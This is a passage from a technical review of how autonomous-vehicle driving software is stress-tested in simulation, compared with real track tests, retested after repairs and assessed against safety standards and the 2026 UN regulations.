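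*Txt2Sce* then cuts each scenario into blocks, such as the weather, a road user, a traffic signal or an obstacle. It alters the blocks and adds them back one at a time, producing a tree in which each scenario has one more block than its parent. If the parent passes and the child fails, the added block is a candidate stressor. This process turned 33 starting scenarios into 4,373. After removing near-duplicates, Ji and colleagues ran 1,832 of them on Autoware and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Nearly two thirds were jerky or unnatural driving, 185 were failures to set off, and 179 were collisions.

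The comparisons are more useful than the totals. Ji and colleagues found that adding a stationary obstacle raised Autoware's error rate by 36.9%, even when the obstacle did not block the path. They also report that 73.7% of collisions happened in rain or fog, but that figure means little without the share of all runs that had such weather. If that share was also about three quarters, the weather did not make collisions more likely.

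They traced some of the behaviours to defects in Autoware's code or design. In one, complex scenes loaded so slowly that the destination arrived after the control modules had started, and the modules then waited for ever. In another, the controller combined high throttle with sharp steering on a slippery road, so the front wheels spun. In the third, a mismatch between two planners trapped the software in a loop. All three kept the car from setting off, and none resembles a road crash. A crash report describes a situation that another company's car got into, but it rarely explains why that car failed, and a different system in the same situation will fail differently, if it fails at all.

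Written reports also leave out whatever the writer did not notice. *Realistic Corner Case Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses several kinds of real-world data, but it also converts everything into text before building a scene. Details such as low sun or a worn lane marking are lost unless the text includes them.

### Edited recordings of real drives

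A camera recording captures such details even if nobody has noticed them. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from a car's six cameras to rebuild the street as a cloud of soft-edged 3D blobs. Each blob has a position, shape, colour and opacity, and a label such as "road" or "vehicle". The program can therefore find free space on the road, insert a 3D model of another car, and redraw the scene from every camera.

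It then searches for a dangerous path for the inserted car. Part of the score for each path, where lower is better, is

*s* = (1 − *c*)(1 + *d*) + γ*c*(1 − *f*)

Here *c* is 1 if the inserted car would hit the ego vehicle on its recorded course and 0 if not, *d* is the closest distance between them, scaled from 0 to 1, and *f* is 1 if the program finds an escape for the ego vehicle. A path that misses scores between 1 and 2. A path that hits scores the penalty γ if there is no escape and 0 if there is one, so the search favours collisions that the ego vehicle could have avoided. The program looks for an escape by trying changes of speed and sideways shifts that keep the car on the road, clear of other traffic and within its physical limits. When the search considered only the inserted car, the program found no escape in 15.0% of conflicts. Including the road and the other traffic reduced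 this to 1.0%.

Xie and colleagues produced at least one valid scenario for 119 of 150 recorded scenes from nuScenes. Three end-to-end driving networks planned a path that led to a collision within three seconds in 1.7% to 2.2% of cases on the original test set and in 19.1% to 21.4% on the edited one. Further training on edited scenes cut the collision rate on the edited set by only about a tenth, or roughly two percentage points. In ten closed-loop scenarios, the networks did best when only a quarter or half of the extra training scenes were edited.

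Xie and colleagues checked realism with FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. *RiskStage* scored 6.78, compared with 23.31 for the better of two video generators. But much of each image still comes from the recording, so a good score is weak evidence that the inserted car looks right. The reconstruction is also much less accurate from viewpoints the program has not been given, which a car reaches when it swerves to avoid a collision. On a standard measure of image error, it scored 34.05 decibels for the original views and 23.12 for new ones, so the squared error was about 12 times as large for the new views. The recording can bring in stressors that nobody modelled, but *RiskStage* itself adds only another vehicle.

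### Generative world models

A world model does not need a recording of the event. It is a neural network that has learned from video and driving data how scenes change, and it generates what the sensors would pick up next. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the usual form:

*p*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ, *c*)

This is the probability of the next observation *o*, given all observations so far, the car's actions *a*, and optional instructions *c*, such as "heavy snow". Because the actions are an input, the model can serve as a closed-loop simulator.

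*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes the most ambitious example. Waymo adapted Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, to produce both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change a scene with a written request, move the road users, or make the car take a different route from the one it drove. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, and a truck facing the wrong way. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

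For the loop, the main attraction is that a tester can request a stressor in the words of the explanation without waiting for someone to model it, though someone still has to think of it. Waymo's demonstrations in February 2026 included a flooded cul-de-sac, two months before one of its cars kept driving on a flooded road. Being able to generate a flood does not mean that the car's decision to keep driving had been tested.

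Waymo calls the results highly realistic but published no measurements with the announcement. Its fleet has presumably never recorded a tornado with lidar, so there is no real recording to compare the generated data with. A partial check would be to train the model without the fleet's recordings of a known condition, such as snow, and then have it generate that condition. Testers could then see whether the driving software behaves the same way on the generated and the recorded data. Checks are most necessary for rare conditions, because Song and colleagues list poor generalisation to under-represented data among the common weaknesses of generative AI in testing.

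*HanoiWorld* (2026) warns that common realism scores, such as FID and its equivalent for video, may ignore whether a scene is physically plausible or relevant to planning. For example, a generated lorry can look perfect but brake in half the distance a real one needs. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) lists a benchmark whose main lesson is that visual quality does not equal success at a task. Small errors can also build up over long runs, because a model learns from recorded histories but in closed-loop use has to continue from its own earlier output. *HelloWorld* (2026), which presents a driving world model with two billion parameters, describes training methods that make the model more robust to this mismatch but do not eliminate it.

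### Feedback from cars in service

A company with cars on the road has driving logs, which are more useful than any public crash report. The logs record what the car detected and planned, so engineers can tell late recognition from hesitant steering. They also include near misses, which crash databases leave out. Waymo describes a simulation that begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and then switches to generated sensor data. Its engineers can also replay a drive in which the car gave way and check whether it could safely have gone first.

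This source is valuable because of its scale. Waymo reported a total of nearly 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. A fleet that has driven that far will have encountered a condition that occurs once in ten million miles about 20 times, and one explained encounter would be enough to build thousands of variants. If the condition occurs once in 500 million miles, though, the chance that the fleet has encountered it is only about one in three.

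Someone also has to pick out the relevant moments from the recorded miles. Hard braking is easy to find in a log, but a car can wrongly drive past a stopped school bus without braking or hitting anything. A filter for near misses, like any other oracle, can miss failures it wasn't designed to detect. Complaints, traffic citations and passenger reports can reveal failures that the car did not record.

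There is little public evidence on how well this works. Waymo's account does not cover how the company selects events, whether engineers explain a failure before they build variants of it, or how many faults the process has exposed. The Volvo system for mining trucks produces a diagnosis but does not carry out the later steps of the loop.

### Do simulated failures recur in reality?

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran one of the first careful comparisons of simulated and track tests. They built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they stopped. The team then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. Of the cases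 that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

These percentages could come from counts as small as 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. With 14 of 15, the true share of simulated passes that fail on the track could be as high as 28% (the 95% upper bound). Even the lower, measured share matters because passes usually far outnumber failures. If 10 of 100 simulated runs fail, then at the measured rates about six of those ten would also fail on the track, as would about six of the 90 that passed. About half of the track failures would then come from scenarios that the loop never examined, because they produced no simulated failure to explain.

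A later experiment shows how the two kinds of error can arise. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while a program inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

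| System and course | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation was wrong in three of the four rows, sometimes predicting failures that did not happen on the real track and sometimes missing ones that did. To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both on the real track and in simulation, so the failures came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. An explanation of the five simulated crashes in the first row could be perfectly faithful and still useless, because it would describe a problem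 that the real car does not have.

Indoor tests with model cars differ greatly from driving a lorry on a motorway, and comparisons using full-size vehicles remain small. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. Measures of the path's shape carried over directly from simulation to the real car, but turning rates did so only after the researchers corrected for the real car's lower speed. The comparison also exposed a fault in the simulator, whose errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other. For safety, the researchers ran real trials only where simulation predicted success, so the trials could not show whether simulated failures also happen in the real car.

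Simulation may still be good enough to choose between two versions of a system. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), the driving policy that did best in simulation also did best in a full-size car, although absolute performance fell as test conditions moved further from the training conditions.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and found only eight that reported pass or fail results or how often a human had to take over. Far more studies compared sensor data or driving paths. These may differ without changing the test result, or match closely even when a small delay turns a pass into a crash. The researchers call for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail.

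### Failures that no real road would cause

Critics of generated tests object that a program rewarded for causing crashes will find unrealistic ones. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes attacking vehicles that use impossible accelerations or timing to cause crashes the tested car could not have prevented, however it was driven. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) shows two earlier generators producing paths that run off the map. Repairing a driving system to handle such scenes would waste engineers' time and might make the system worse at ordinary driving.

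One check is to replay each collision with a model of a careful driver in place of the system under test, and count the collision against the system only if that driver would have avoided it. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. With the driver model from a UN regulation, 88.7% of their generated collisions counted against the system, about twice the share for the best competing generator. The share was 79.7% with a Japanese model and 97.1% with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Only 2.2% of the collisions were unavoidable under all three. At roundabouts, however, the share under the UN model fell to 57.5%, partly because a driver model that only brakes has fewer ways to avoid a collision when cars approach from the side.

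This check removes impossible tests, but it does not show that the remaining ones are realistic. The model driver reacts to the positions and speeds in the simulation, not to camera images. If a badly drawn lorry makes the car misread its camera images, the model driver still stops in time, and the check counts a graphics error as the car's failure. The check can also remove useful tests, because some crashes on real roads are unavoidable and it still matters whether the car brakes and hits at 15 miles per hour or at 40.

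Another approach is to require generated traffic to resemble recorded traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) picks dangerous movements only from those that are likely under a model of human driving, and only where the car can still escape. This rules out vehicles that leap sideways. But resemblance to recorded traffic is a poor test for corner cases, because the recordings contain so few of them. A strict enough filter would reject a driver going the wrong way down a motorway, which Waymo's cars have encountered.

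Only physical tests can show whether the cause of a simulated failure exists outside the simulator, and no team can afford to run one for every generated scene. A good explanation reduces the number of tests needed. If 500 simulated crashes all appear to happen because the car detects a pale trailer too late against a bright sky, the team can park a pale trailer on a track on a bright day and measure how far away the car first detects it.

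## What does a passed retest show about safety?

If the track test confirms that the car detects a pale trailer too late against a bright sky, engineers can retrain the perception network, add a rule or monitor, change the sensors, or restrict where and when the car drives. Each repair can fail in a different way, so each needs a different retest.

Retraining makes sense if the network's training data included too few pale trailers. But it changes weights that the network also uses for everything else, so the car's behaviour may change in any situation. A rule, such as slowing down for any large object that the lidar detects and the camera misses, doesn't change the network and applies only when its condition holds. The main risk with a rule is false alarms, and a team that gets too many may switch it off.

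If the camera overexposes the sky and the trailer's edge never appears in the image, retraining can't recover it, and the car needs a better camera or another kind of sensor. Recordings from the old hardware no longer match what the new hardware captures, so testers have to rebuild part of the test library. Restricting the conditions in which the car may drive is usually the quickest repair, and Waymo did this after its car kept driving along a flooded road. A restriction works only if the car can tell when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, so the retest should include clouds parting mid-journey.

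### Four groups of scenarios

A retest should start by repeating the original failure scenario many times, because a single pass may be luck. Variants of that scenario show whether the repair still works when speed, distance and background change. Held-out scenarios with the same stressor show whether the system can handle pale trailers in general or only the ones used in the repair. Ordinary driving scenarios can reveal faults that the repair introduced.

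Testers should hold out whole roads and whole trailer models from training. If they instead split 1,000 variants of one scene at random, the held-out half will look almost the same as the training half. They also shouldn't use the held-out scenarios to choose between versions of the system, because the chosen version may just happen to suit those scenarios.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, followed most of this design. They reconstructed 140 real street scenes and inserted a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle. Each scene had a control with the same vehicle and no pedestrian. They trained driving models on 100 of the streets for five rounds, each time adding more scenes with the timings at which the model still failed. They used another 20 streets to choose between versions and kept the last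 20 unused until the final test.

On the sealed streets, the collision-free rate of one model, ReCogDrive, rose from 39.0% to 76.5%. When Luo and colleagues left the controls out of the training data, the collision-free rate reached 94.4%, compared with 75.1% for the same training with controls. But the model had learned to brake indiscriminately, and its progress score on streets with no pedestrian fell to 0.22, compared with 0.67 when trained with controls. In a retest with only pedestrian scenes, the worse version would have scored higher.

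After the repair, the model was much better at slowing down before it reached the parked van, but its score for braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only from 0.045 to 0.185. The headline figure is therefore somewhat misleading, even with the controls. Slowing down near a parked van is good driving, and the examples the model learned from included it. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a hedge would be a better test of whether the car now reacts to people.

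The retest also has to be closed-loop, meaning that the model drives the simulated car. After training, another model, AutoVLA, improved from 26.1% to 57.9% when Luo and colleagues checked its planned paths at fixed points. But when the trained model drove the car, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6% before training. Two further rounds of closed-loop training cut this to 12.3%.

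On a test track with a dummy pedestrian, ReCogDrive passed safely in one of five runs before training and four of five after the first stage. The version with closed-loop training passed safely in only two of five, although it had done twice as well as the first-stage version in simulation. With so few runs, even the difference between one and four could easily be chance, but the track results did not support the ranking from simulation.

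### Overfitting to the failures already found

A system can pass a retest because it has memorised the kind of scene in the test. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured this with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Each pair shares the same location and traffic, but one route contains a familiar CARLA scenario and the other changes something, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal.

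Across seven driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. One of the better models, SimLingo, dropped from 79.3% to 55.0%. A rule-based program with access to the true positions of everything in the scene dropped only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the changed routes were not much harder in themselves. The worst case was a wall across the road, usually printed with a picture of a road. The four strongest models all failed completely, including one with lidar, which should have detected a solid object. (Gerstenecker and colleagues tested existing models and did not repair them.)

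A retest from the same generator as the repair, like part of SPHINX's test pool, resembles the familiar half of these pairs.

Overfitting isn't inevitable, though. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* describes ADV-0, a method that trains a driving policy against simulated attackers that keep adapting to it. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) compares the trained policies with ones that had learned only from recorded traffic:

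| Test traffic | Crash rate, trained on recorded traffic | Crash rate, trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-0's own attackers | 37.4% | 28.9% |
| Attackers from another generator, SAGE | 33.9% | 26.3% |
| Ordinary recorded traffic | 20.9% | 15.9% |

Most of the gain carried over to attackers the policy had not encountered before, and ordinary driving improved as well. All the tests used the same simulator, so they don't show whether the gain would hold in another simulator or on a real road.

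### Losses elsewhere after retraining

Other experiments found that retraining damaged abilities the system already had. In *MindDrive* (2025), two passes of reinforcement learning gave the best result, and further passes cut the success rate from 55.1% to 45.1%, a drop the researchers attribute to forgetting. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that retraining a whole model by reinforcement learning produced an excellent collision score of 0.99 but overly cautious driving with little progress. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) gives a likely reason for such caution in training against attackers. If the attacks are too hard, the policy gets no useful signal about how to avoid them and learns to drive too cautiously.

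Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough measurement in *ContinualDrive*. They treated each of two planners as the version in service and updated it with recorded driving, one scenario type at a time. These were routine updates, not repairs aimed at diagnosed failures. In 24 series of updates, no final version drove measurably better in closed-loop tests than the version it was meant to replace.

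Li and colleagues found that, across 12 series for PlanTF, one of the planners, the updates turned 146 scenarios from passes into failures and 56 from failures into passes. In six of the series, the final version's planned paths were closer to the human driver's than before, so a team that checked only this distance would have approved six updates that made the car drive worse.

Mixing in old data can prevent much of the damage. When Li and colleagues trained only small added layers in the other planner, it failed 28 of the 48 scenarios it had originally passed and passed two it had originally failed. When they also replayed stored examples from earlier updates, it lost one scenario and gained two. Replay could not protect against damage from the first update because no examples had been stored yet. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that a separate added module substantially reduced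 forgetting in driving models built on vision-language models, but in Li and colleagues' experiment such layers gave no protection on their own.

Some changes between pass and fail are noise from training. Two PlanTF versions that differed only in the random seed got different results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. A team that finds five new failures after a repair therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the repair caused them. It could retrain the system a few times without the repair data and count how many scenarios still change.

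The number of scenarios also limits what a retest can detect. With 56 scenarios, Li and colleagues could reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.14 to 0.17 in a driving score that runs from 0 to 1. A repair could therefore make ordinary driving noticeably worse without causing a significant change in the score.

### From test failures to road risk

A failure rate from the loop is not a risk on the road, because the loop deliberately tests rare and difficult scenes. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each failure according to how common its scenario is in real driving:

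failure rate on the road ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of test runs, and *f*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the run of scenario *x*ᵢ fails and 0 if it passes. *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of meeting that scenario on the road, and *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the test generator produces it.

In an invented example, a pale trailer appears against a bright sky in 1 of 100,000 drives. The glare is severe in 20% of those drives and mild in the rest. The car fails 80% of the time in severe glare and 30% of the time in mild glare. A search for failures puts 900 of its 1,000 runs in severe glare, where 720 fail, and 100 in mild glare, where 30 fail, so its raw failure rate is 75%.

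Each severe run has a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each mild run has a weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8. The weighted failure rate is (720 × 0.22 + 30 × 8)/1,000, or 40%. The stressor occurs in 1 drive in 100,000, or 10 per million, so it adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 failures per million drives.

The 30 mild failures make up only 4% of the failures but 60% of the estimate. If the tests had happened to produce 20 mild failures instead of 30, the estimate would have been 32%. Testers can make the estimate steadier by running more of the common, mild cases, which a search for failures tends to avoid. Weighting cannot correct for a scenario that the generator never produces, because its *q* is zero.

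The hardest number to obtain is *p*, how often pale trailers appear against bright skies. If the estimate of *p* is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the result. The calculation also assumes that the car fails as often in reality as in the simulator.

Suppose retraining cuts the failure rate with the stressor from 40% to 2%. The risk from the stressor then drops from 4 failures per million drives to 0.2. If the same retraining introduces a fault that occurs once in 200,000 ordinary drives, that adds 5 failures per million, and the retrained car is more dangerous than the old one. The team would need about 600,000 ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the new fault at least once, and a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss it.

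### How many kinds of failure are still unseen?

Weighting covers only the failures that testers have found. To estimate what remains, they can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. If testers draw scenarios at random and diagnose *N* failures, and *N*₁ of these have a mechanism that appears only once in the list, then

share of further failures with a new mechanism ≈ *N*₁/*N*

With 12 such failures out of 200, the Good-Turing estimate is 6%. If the testers removed each failure from the list in turn and looked for its mechanism among the other 199, they would not find it for exactly those 12. The next failure should therefore have a new mechanism about 6% of the time.

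The estimate works only if the failures are independent draws from the same source, and a targeted search breaks that assumption. If the team adds 800 variants of its most common mechanisms, the list grows to 1,000 failures, still with 12 one-offs, and the estimate falls to 1.2%. If it instead makes variants of the 12 rare mechanisms that also cause failures, no one-offs remain and the estimate falls to zero. In both cases the estimate falls even though the team hasn't searched anywhere new. A search that rewards variety can raise the estimate by collecting more one-off failures than random testing would.

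A team can correct this by also running a random sample, drawn in proportion to real driving, and using only that sample's failures for the estimate. The sample also gives an absolute rate. If one random run in 1,000 fails, collecting 200 failures takes 200,000 runs. The 12 one-offs then give an estimate of 12/200,000, or about 60 failures per million drives, from unseen mechanisms. That is 15 times as many as the trailer causes in the example above, so repairing the trailer problem would remove only a small part of the risk.

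At the nine minutes per run that CART needed, a sample of 200,000 runs would take 30,000 hours of simulation. After a repair, the system may fail in different ways, so the old list no longer describes it well. The estimate also depends on the diagnoses. Fewer failures look new if testers group crashes by outcome, and more look new if a language model words the same cause in two ways. The 6% covers only what the simulator can produce. A similar count of failures from cars in service would cover more, provided the company investigates every failure and not just the interesting ones.

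### Standards and regulations

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable and evaluate the risk from unknown ones, for example through random tests or long drives on real roads. They set and justify the acceptance criteria themselves. The standard also requires monitoring in the field after release.

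UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. If the argument relies on simulation, the manufacturer has to show that the simulation is valid. The manufacturer also has to track indicators in service that would reveal a false assumption. For example, a pedestrian detector might miss people more often than stated in the safety case. UL 4600 does not set a fixed driving test that a car must pass.

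Binding rules now take a similar approach. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026. The regulations require audited safety management throughout the system's life, credible testing, and structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Manufacturers must also fit a data recorder and monitor and report on performance in service.

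GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as required. UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained at a session in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore can't satisfy the rules just by passing a retest. It has to argue why the retest's scenarios, run in that simulator, are good enough evidence.

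The rules take two legal forms. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country must implement through its own domestic process, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The other is draft UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated July 30, the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027. In November 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles submitted guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as covering test environments, the safety case and monitoring after deployment.

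The European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, require a safety management system and reports from vehicles in service, as well as validated simulation tools. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes mainly through investigations and recalls, as it did over the school buses. Xinhua's interview with a UN official includes the United States among the markets that have endorsed the global regulation, but American manufacturers do not have to follow it until domestic rules implement it.

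None of these frameworks is based on explanations of a network's decisions. The UN requirements described by Xinhua, UN News and GlobalAutoRegs include no attribution maps, concepts or written diagnoses. A safety case explains why the manufacturer believes the car is safe, but not why the car braked. ISO 21448 comes closest, because it requires manufacturers to identify the triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies behind hazardous behaviour. They can do that by changing one condition at a time in a simulator, without looking inside the network.
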